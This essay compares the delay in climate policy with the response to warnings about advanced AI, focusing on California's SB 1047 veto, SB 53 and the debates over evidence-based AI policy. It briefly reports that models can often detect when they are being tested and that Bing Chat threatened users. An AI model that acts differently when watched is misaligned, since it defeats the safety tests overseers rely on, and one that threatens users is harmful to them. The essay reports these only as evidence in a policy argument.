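# Which explanations of climate policy delay carry over to warnings about advanced AI

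## The delay in climate policy and how to test the comparison with AI

Scientists warned governments about global warming decades before any treaty obliged a country to limit its emissions. Since 2023, AI researchers and company executives have issued grave warnings about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones developers expect to build. Several writers have asked whether AI policy will be delayed in the same way. The answer depends on why climate policy was delayed, and scholars disagree about that.

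The policy lag is the time between an authoritative scientific warning and a binding rule that responds to it. A delay explanation is a proposed cause of that lag, such as industry lobbying.

### The climate record, 1979 to 2015

Advisers to President Lyndon Johnson raised the carbon dioxide problem in 1965, but they could not say how much warming to expect. Rahmstorf (2015) recounts that they needed better models and more powerful computers to do so. President Carter's science adviser later asked the National Academy of Sciences for a summary that policymakers could use, and a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to prepare it. In 1979, the group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the earth by about 3°C, a figure that later research has confirmed. In *The Charney Report* (2019), Nicholls calls the result the first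 comprehensive assessment of climate change due to carbon dioxide.

Nine years later James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988) that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began. He said with a high degree of confidence that the greenhouse effect was the cause, and added that the warming was already changing the odds of summer heat waves. His bluntest line, which Salem Press reprints, was that the greenhouse effect "has been detected, and it is changing our climate now". The famous "99 percent", which appears in a chapter from the National Academies Press, referred only to whether the warming was real. Temperatures had risen by 0.4°C in two decades, three times the standard deviation, and chance alone had less than a 1% probability of producing that rise.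 Hansen gave no percentage for the cause of the warming.

The treaties followed slowly:

| Year | Event | Legal force over emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | None |
| 1988 | Hansen testifies; governments create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | None |
| 1990 | First IPCC assessment | None |
| 1992 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Developed countries agree to "take the lead", without binding national limits |
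| 1997 | Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol | Binding targets for most developed countries, once in force |
| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force | Targets bind the countries that ratified |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | A shared temperature goal; each country chooses its own pledge |

The lag is 26 years if measured from the Charney report to the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force, and 15 years if measured from the first IPCC assessment. The United States never ratified Kyoto, so the treaty did not end the lag for American emissions.

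The policy lag shows when a binding rule arrived, but the rule may still be inadequate. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports full legal compliance with Kyoto's emission commitments, yet also reports that global carbon dioxide emissions had climbed about 60% above their 1990 level. People released more fossil carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the 240 years before (804 billion).

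### Five explanations for the delay

The demand for proof is the position that government should not restrict an activity until someone has shown its harm. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway gave the best-known account of it in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which follows a small group of scientists who disputed the evidence on tobacco and later on climate. The demand is especially dangerous for a slow physical system, because much of the harm is already on its way by the time the proof is visible. In the foreword to the Charney report, the National Research Council noted that the ocean would slow the observable change and warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Honest and paid sceptics both demand proof, which makes it hard for a historian to tell them apart.

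Concentrated interests are small groups that would bear most of a rule's cost, and so have more reason to organise than the many people who would benefit. The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Stoddard and colleagues describe how fossil fuel companies first attacked climate science and later lobbied to weaken policy while professing support for the Paris Agreement. They attribute the agreement's lack of any explicit mention of reducing fossil fuel use to this lobbying. Some of the interests are states, so keeping oil companies out of the negotiations would not have kept out the governments that own some of them.

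Security framing means treating an issue mainly as a matter of national strength or rivalry with other states. Stoddard and colleagues think accounts of climate policy have oddly neglected it. States compete for oil and gas and use military force to protect the supply, and armed forces burn a great deal of fuel themselves. If the US military were a country, it would rank 55th in the world for greenhouse gas emissions, above Portugal and Sweden. These facts show that states had a security motive to delay climate policy, but they are weaker evidence that this motive delayed any particular rule. Of the five explanations, this one has the least evidence from climate policy.

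A position on a risk can also become a mark of party loyalty, a process known as partisan capture. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap documented it in 2011, using a decade of US polling in which Democrats and Republicans moved apart on global warming. Stoddard and colleagues trace part of this process to conservative think tanks with ties to the industry, which promoted the denial that became a major theme of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. But they also fault the United States under Democratic presidents, whose negotiators worked to weaken the distinction between what rich and poor countries owed, so the Republican Party was not the only cause of delay in those years.

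The last explanation is the lack of a substitute, meaning a safer, affordable way to get the benefits of a risky activity. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay from 2023, puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at roughly 400 times the present one. On this view, governments could not mandate clean power until voters would accept it. Cheap substitutes have not been enough, though. Stoddard and colleagues find that, up to 2021, modern renewables had mostly added to the world's energy supply without displacing fossil fuels. They also describe a substitute that may itself cause delay, because the promise of removing carbon from the air later gives governments a reason to cut emissions less now.

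### How much each one explains

Stoddard and colleagues examine nine kinds of explanation, from treaty design and economics to the way people imagine the future. They decline to reduce these to one story, but they identify power as the common theme. They deliberately favoured contributors with a record of criticising orthodox views, who were likely to find fault with entrenched power, so their review is more useful for listing causes than for measuring how much each one mattered.

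The sharper dispute is over free-riding, in which each country hopes that others will pay for a stable climate. On the traditional account, this keeps countries from acting without a treaty. In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that this account misdiagnoses the delay, and that conflict within countries over who pays explains more of it. If free-riding explained the delay, they reason, governments would match one another's efforts and would do nothing without a formal agreement that restrains free riders. They find that the record supports neither prediction.

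Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied to that argument in *Comment*. A simple model shows why the two predictions are open to question. Suppose there are n identical countries, and each gains b from every tonne that anyone cuts. A selfish country will keep cutting until the next tonne costs it b, but the world would do better if every country kept going until the next tonne cost n × b. The gap between these two levels of cuts is the free-riding problem. Yet in this model every country makes some cuts without a treaty, and none of them adjusts its cuts to what the others do. Finding that a government acts alone, or ignores what other countries do, therefore does not refute the free-riding account.

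Later evidence is also mixed. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report three experiments in ten major emitting countries, which tested whether one government's pledge raises public support for ambitious policy elsewhere. Unconditional pledges did, but pledges of the form "we will if you will" did not. This is evidence against the view that conditional bargains win public support, but it also shows that foreign governments' promises can affect support at home.

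If domestic conflict caused most of the delay in climate policy, the most useful evidence about AI will come from election spending and legislative fights. If the main cause was fear of other countries, summits and the rivalry between the United States and China are better places to look.

### What the AI warnings claim

Some warnings concern misuse, in which people use AI systems to do serious harm, such as building biological weapons. Others concern loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can reliably correct or stop it. Some researchers think either could lead to human extinction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, raised both bioweapons and superintelligent systems in October 2023. He told the Guardian that the world must not delay and suggested starting with a body like the IPCC, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk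 Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. In a survey cited by The Texas Orator (2024), the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Almost half put it at 10% or more. These are opinions and, unlike Charney's 3°C, are not based on a physical model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a leading statement of the sceptical view, argues that AI is a tool which people can keep under control without drastic policy. A contributor to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* takes a middle position, arguing that the danger is not yet pressing but that developers who want to build systems more intelligent than people will eventually have to face it.

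Delay is a fault only if the warning is sound. People who call the 26 years after Charney a failure can do so because they know Charney's group was right, but nobody knows whether the warnings about AI catastrophe are right. If they are false, a government that ignored them for 26 years would have spared its citizens considerable unnecessary burdens.

Governments need not wait to find out whether a catastrophe is coming before they act. Suppose it has probability p, early action would prevent a loss L if it were coming, and the action costs C either way. Acting early is worth it, on average, when p × L is greater than C. The preventable loss must therefore exceed twenty times the cost if p is 5%, or a thousand times the cost if p is one in a thousand. Demanding proof means ignoring this calculation until p is close to one. The economist Martin Weitzman argued against that approach to climate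 change using the idea of a fat tail, a probability distribution in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly. These outcomes can dominate the expected loss even though each is unlikely.

In 2026, an energy-policy researcher applied Weitzman's argument to AI in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies guardrails now. A known weakness of this argument is that a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined catastrophe, so someone still has to show that the probability, p, is more than a guess. The harm from precaution, C, is also not small if slower AI means slower medical progress.

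The causes of a policy's delay do not depend on whether the policy was a good one. For example, researchers can find out whether lobbying killed a bill while people still disagree about whether it should have passed.

### Earlier comparisons of the two risks

The article in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its risks are global, possibly irreversible and possibly existential. It argues that the timing differs, since the worst climate harms lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years, so work on reducing them has to begin at once. It also draws lessons from energy policy, including that local communities resist large projects that don't benefit them and that support for displaced workers must be planned in advance. Finally, it warns that good ideas may achieve little, as many sound climate policies, including carbon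 prices, have gone unadopted at the federal level for years.

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, is mostly about the climate movement's mistakes. The movement presented 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, which the science had never described, and then had to explain itself when 2024 became the first full year above that level. It also treated adaptation as surrender, dismissed China too early, relied on facts and fear to persuade people, and expected that a big enough disaster would force action. The 1.5°C mistake is a fair caution for anyone who ties AI warnings to a date. Forecasting catastrophe within a few years creates urgency, but the forecaster can look foolish if the date passes without one.

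The campaigner thinks the comparison fails in three ways. Climate change has billions of emitters, whereas only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for AI, which might make AI easier to address. The promised benefits of AI are so large that restraint is harder to argue for ("Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer"). And climate scientists had years to build a consensus, while AI safety advocates lack one and may not have time to build it.

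The first two points need qualification. A small number of companies is easier to regulate, but on Olson's logic it can also organise against regulation more easily. The remark about cancer understates the benefits of coal and oil, which heated homes and powered most of modern industry. The situation eventually changed for fossil fuels because other sources could supply some of the same benefits. For advanced AI, the corresponding question is whether any substitute could do the same.

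Second Thoughts comes closest to addressing that question. The essay argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI, so it may never win on price the way solar power has begun to. It adds that AI capabilities, and especially AI risks, can't be measured objectively the way warming can. In AI's favour, it says that the direct cost of safety work is modest compared with the trillions needed to rebuild energy systems, and that many people inside the AI industry admit there is a problem.

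Academic work on the comparison is recent. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, apply lessons from climate policy to AI regulation. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two risks on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, timing, accountability and cost. Ojanen concludes that climate may be the harder long-term problem because it involves a clearer conflict between present and future generations. This contrasts with the usual view that AI's speed makes it the worse problem. Both can be right, because a danger that arrives within the lifetime of today's voters gives them a selfish reason to act but less time to do so.

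Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that climate change and AI safety now both lack political will more than they lack technical solutions. If that is right for AI, the missing-substitute explanation is much weaker there. Others would say that no one yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe.

### A test in four questions

Most of these comparisons set the general features of one risk beside those of the other and draw lessons. That is useful, but almost any two large problems will look alike at sufficient distance. A stricter way is to take one AI decision at a time, find its closest climate counterpart, and ask:

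1. Are the conditions for the explanation present?
2. Is its effect visible in the record?
3. Would policy plausibly have come sooner without it?
4. What differs from the climate case?

An explanation carries over to AI if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The fossil fuel industry can serve as a trial run. The conditions were clearly present, since rapid emission cuts threatened the companies' business. The effect is visible in the record of lobbying, and perhaps in the text of the Paris Agreement. The third question is much harder to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1990s without oil companies. The evidence has to be indirect: who cast the deciding vote and what reasons they gave, whether a bill lost support after the lobbying began, and whether a similar measure passed in a place where the industry was weak.

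The answer to the third question can also be misleading. Suppose that lobbying and party hostility were each enough to sink a bill. The bill would have failed even if one of them had been absent, so neither seems to have caused any delay when considered alone, although together they did. It is then reasonable to conclude that both contributed and that the record can't show how much each did, and an analyst who names only one cause has probably not looked far enough.

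The fourth question is meant to rule out resemblances that are real but irrelevant. Three differences in particular could undermine the comparison. AI develops much faster than the climate warms, it has no agreed measure like temperature, and it has security value, meaning the military, intelligence or strategic advantage that a technology gives the state that has it. Oil had security value too, but a state could cut emissions by getting its energy from other sources, whereas a state that limits advanced AI may be limiting the advantage itself.

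## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the demand for proof

In 2024 California came close to enacting the first US state law aimed at catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The bill, SB 1047, was written by state senator Scott Wiener. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that AI rules must rest on evidence. Exactly a year later he signed a much narrower law, SB 53. Opponents of SB 1047 said openly that the harms were unproven, so the episode is a good test of whether the demand for proof carries over from climate policy.

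### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and some models that developers make by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The thresholds for fine-tuning were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

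The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

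Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train a covered model.

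The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model if a violation caused injury or damage, or put the public in imminent danger, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

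Supporters thought the bill was modest. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that companies would not need a licence to train a model.

### What opponents said about the evidence

A coalition of technology and business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the R Street Institute, urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, according to the copy of their letter published by NetChoice (2024), another signatory.

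Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a more careful case in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that the science of testing was too young. Developers had no standardised way to find out whether a model could cause critical harm, she said, yet the bill would have made them liable on the basis of guidance that nobody had written.

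The complaint about testing is the stronger of the two. A government can check compliance with a carbon dioxide limit by measuring emissions, even if it is unsure how much damage each tonne does, but to enforce a ban on "unreasonable risk" from an AI model it needs some way to recognise that risk. Still, the bill required developers to take reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law, and courts apply that standard to new technologies without waiting for an official test.

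Lofgren and seven other California members of Congress then urged Newsom to veto the bill, which they said offered "very little public safety benefit", as Government Technology reported. Legislators amended the bill, and House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter in its own letter to Newsom. Whatever Lofgren's motives, a business lobby used an elected Democrat's doubts.

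Other objections had little to do with evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained of "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault and shutdown requirements. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims and maintained that innovation and safety support each other.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

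In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the plainest form of the demand for proof, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill because it picked out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He added that large models would face strict rules even when people used them for basic tasks.

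Newsom also said the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI capabilities were heading. This is a milder demand than proof of harm, because such a study is itself a forecast. But in the space of a month, he signed more than a dozen AI bills on what he called "specific, known risks", which people had already seen cause harm, and then vetoed this one, which addressed harms that experts only predicted. That fits the demand for proof, although the bills he signed may also have worried the largest developers less.

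In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener objected that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework should rest on "empirical data".

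The closest climate counterpart is the US government's position in 1990. President George H. W. Bush hosted a White House conference on global change that April, where he stressed scientific uncertainty and called for more research. Several European governments wanted emission targets. Congress set up a national research programme later that year. Like Newsom, Bush accepted the need for research but declined to impose restrictions until it was further along.

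### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers for the missing analysis, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so a cynic might have expected the report to justify doing nothing.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but they argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They observed that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

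The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on limited evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm, especially if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps.

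The researchers also reported that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make safety tests less reliable.

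Waiting had therefore produced some of the evidence that Newsom wanted. But the companies had published much of it voluntarily, and he could not have known in 2024 that they would.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the final text, and comparing it with SB 1047 shows how much had gone:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
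| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | Large developers must follow a safety framework that they write themselves |
| Full shutdown | Capability required before training | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
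| Computing clusters | Operators must identify certain customers | Dropped |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; mostly events that caused actual harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight board | Board of Frontier Models | Dropped |
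| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models.

Both bills use the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom had objected at length to regulating models by their size, yet he signed a law that does so and adds a test of the developer's size. That objection therefore probably did not decide the veto. The changes that plausibly mattered were to the cost and force of the duties.

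A lack of evidence also can't explain why legislators cut independent audits from SB 53 during 2025. The bill had earlier included audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and reduced the penalties "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They did so although the expert report had named third-party evaluation as a key way to make companies more transparent.

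The demand for proof probably delayed California's disclosure rules by about a year, since new state laws usually take effect the following January. It may also have helped defeat the release ban and the shutdown requirement, but business opposition alone might have been enough. California turned a request for research into a disclosure law within a year, whereas the federal climate programme of 1990 produced decades of assessments without leading to a national cap on emissions.

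### The argument against waiting for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make the most direct case against Newsom and Lofgren's position. They accept that policy needs evidence, but object to setting the standard so high that governments neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

One problem with demanding proof is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler prejudice persists in the model's choice of words. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights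 before breaking apart on its tenth.

The researchers are another source of bias. Many work for AI companies or have taken money from them, and a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights and ethical principles.

These distortions are real, but some can make AI look more dangerous than it is. Companies gain from exaggerating what their models can do, and a safety researcher who finds something alarming gets more attention than one who finds nothing. Showing that the evidence is biased doesn't establish how large the risk is.

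The argument about waiting is stronger. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents may turn up in court. A developer that isn't required to record risks therefore has a reason not to. If the government waits to act until it has evidence that only the developer could produce, the evidence may never appear.

Casper and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulator may ban an ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for example by requiring records and disclosures, as nutrition labels do for food. Regulators who know little about a risk can have good reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce information.

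They list 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

SB 1047 combined a ban on risky releases with process regulation, such as audits and incident reports. Casper and colleagues' reasoning implies that thin evidence counted against the ban but in favour of the audits and reports. Newsom could not veto only part of the bill, so he had to accept or reject all of it. SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation, and in that sense is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend.

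Their distinction also helps judge whether a demand for evidence is sincere. Someone who only wants better evidence should welcome an inexpensive rule that collects it. SB 53's main purpose is to gather evidence, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to oppose it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents of the bill, and both had signed the letter that called the harms theoretical. They may have had other reasons, such as a preference for federal rules, and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late amendments.

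Casper and colleagues answer the worry that process rules such as disclosure will lead to heavier regulation, but they underrate the risk that these rules will take its place. A legislature that has passed a transparency law can claim to have dealt with the problem. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco companies in the 1960s lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets rather than something more forceful.

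### How much the old quotations show

Casper and colleagues also print three quotations without attribution and invite the reader to guess who said each. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer opposed climate action, calling the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In 2024, Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote about SB 1047 that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

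The guessing game is an effective device, but it proves little because the quotations have to leave out what each person was talking about. In Lofgren's letter to Wiener, the remark about current evidence concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She may have been wrong, but her claim was narrow, and she backed it with a federal report from the month before that had advised against restricting those models at that time.

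Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar motives. Suppose nine in ten people who argue in bad faith say "we need more evidence", and so do eight in ten honest sceptics. A listener who hears the phrase then learns almost nothing about whether the speaker is arguing in bad faith.

The choice of cases also matters, because tobacco and climate are famous for warnings that were right. A call for more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have sounded just like the three already quoted, but that warning turned out to be wrong. That year the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, asked for more research and required a warning label in the meantime. Later work found that the mechanism in rats does not apply to people, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

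The tobacco companies were found to have deceived the public because their own research had confirmed the dangers of smoking while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Establishing bad faith in AI policy would take similar evidence, such as internal documents. The comparison with the oil company Exxon depends on that kind of evidence.

Casper and colleagues have a better point about conflicts of interest. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published a leading call for evidence-based AI policy in 2024, and five of the 17, including Li, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a general note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties did not settle what the California report concluded. Li later co-led that report, with Bommasani as a lead writer,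 and it supported acting before harm occurs.

### The case for a high standard

In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse. They also called for incident reporting and outside testing, though Casper and colleagues fault the article for being vague about what regulators should do. Both groups want governments to help produce evidence, and they differ mainly over how much evidence governments need before imposing a restriction.

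Bommasani's side emphasizes marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to existing dangers. If the chance of a biological attack in some year is 1% without AI and 1.1% with it, a perfect AI rule could remove at most 0.1 percentage points, and better control over who can buy dangerous biological materials might achieve more. Focusing on marginal risk is sensible for misuse, but it helps much less with loss of control, where all of the risk is marginal because none exists without advanced AI.

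Some supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to agree in advance on which findings should trigger which rules. People who disagree about whether dangerous abilities will appear could still agree on what to do if they did. Sceptics who demand proof would then have to say what evidence would be enough and commit to acting on it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "is not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the prediction. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits. For an AI catastrophe, there are no earlier cases to count and no accepted theory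 to calculate from, so a figure such as 5% may look like a measurement when it is only a hunch. A government that restricts an industry on that basis places real burdens on citizens because of a number that nobody can check.

The argument is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't support doing nothing. If nobody can estimate the probability, we can't assume it is negligible. A governor who vetoes a bill because the risk is speculative is also guessing. It is more defensible to favour measures that would be worth having across a wide range of probabilities, and disclosure rules are inexpensive enough to qualify.

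Sceptics also warn that failed predictions erode public trust. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental rules still cite his prediction. In a smaller example from AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

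When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster should lose more credibility the more likely they said it was. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster and a sceptic who sees no risk at all. If the forecaster gave a 50% chance of catastrophe within five years and none occurs, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 33%. If the forecaster said 5%, it should fall only to about 49%. The public is unlikely to be so careful, and people who give modest warnings may lose credibility when other people's dramatic warnings prove wrong.

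### Who supplies evidence to regulators

Businesses that want AI policy to follow the evidence might be expected to supply a lot of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they do so in comments to the US federal government. The study collected 13,698 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns left 2,664, and the study counted the sources cited in each.

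A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many at the same length, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited more legal sources than individual companies did, but not significantly more research.

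Businesses were not significantly more likely than other groups to cite their own work, so the results don't support a simple story in which industry floods regulators with its own science. Just 38 organisations of several kinds produced more than half of all self-citations. When businesses did cite their own research, about 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues think that the small number of citations from businesses conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a delay tactic. Their data can't establish that, because they did not examine what each citation was for and could not measure whether the citations influenced regulators. A company may also know things about its own products that no published source contains, and the businesses that commented are not necessarily the ones that called for evidence. The low number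 of citations is still a good reason to ask companies that call for a high standard of evidence to meet it in their own submissions.

### Doubting a theory and doubting a forecast

Climate sceptics and AI sceptics may use the same words, but they doubt different kinds of claim. By 1990 scientists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, had measured its rise in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and had long temperature records to compare with that rise. Singer was disputing a physical theory already supported by a lot of data.

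Lofgren and the technology groups were disputing forecasts about systems that mostly did not exist yet. No accepted theory predicts a model's dangerous abilities from the amount of computing used to train it, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger. It was more reasonable to doubt a prediction of AI catastrophe in 2024 than to doubt global warming in 1990.

The difference between the climate and AI warnings is one of degree. Climate scientists also predicted damage before anyone could detect it, and the Charney group used models for its 1979 estimate, when warming had barely begun to show. But they were forecasting how a known system would respond to carbon dioxide, while AI forecasts also depend on what engineers will invent.

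There are better grounds for doubting warnings about advanced AI than there were for doubting climate change, but waiting for proof could be more dangerous. Warming is gradual, so governments that waited for clear proof lost decades but could still prevent much of the harm. If an AI catastrophe were sudden, there might be no conclusive proof until it happened.

Testing can narrow the gap, since once a developer builds a model, people can test it instead of only forecasting what it will do. But the warnings then concern the next model, and a sceptic who accepts every test result on existing systems can still correctly say that nobody has shown what future ones will do.

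## AI companies' warnings about their own products

The case that Exxon misled the public about global warming rests largely on the work of its own scientists. The heads of the leading AI companies have said openly that their products could cause a catastrophe, which Exxon's executives never did. Three and a half years after the best known of those warnings, the United States still had no federal law limiting what the companies build, even though public warnings ought to speed up AI policy if public doubt delayed climate policy.

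### What Exxon forecast and what it told the public

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 review in *Science* by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, compared ExxonMobil's old forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside sources. A projection counted as accurate if its trend matched the observed one within the margin of error. The researchers then repeated the test, allowing for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels.

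Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on which reasonable counting method is used. Ten of the 16 matched the temperature record, or 10 of 12 if each graph or table counts only once. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, consistent with forecasts by academic and government scientists at the time. They also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

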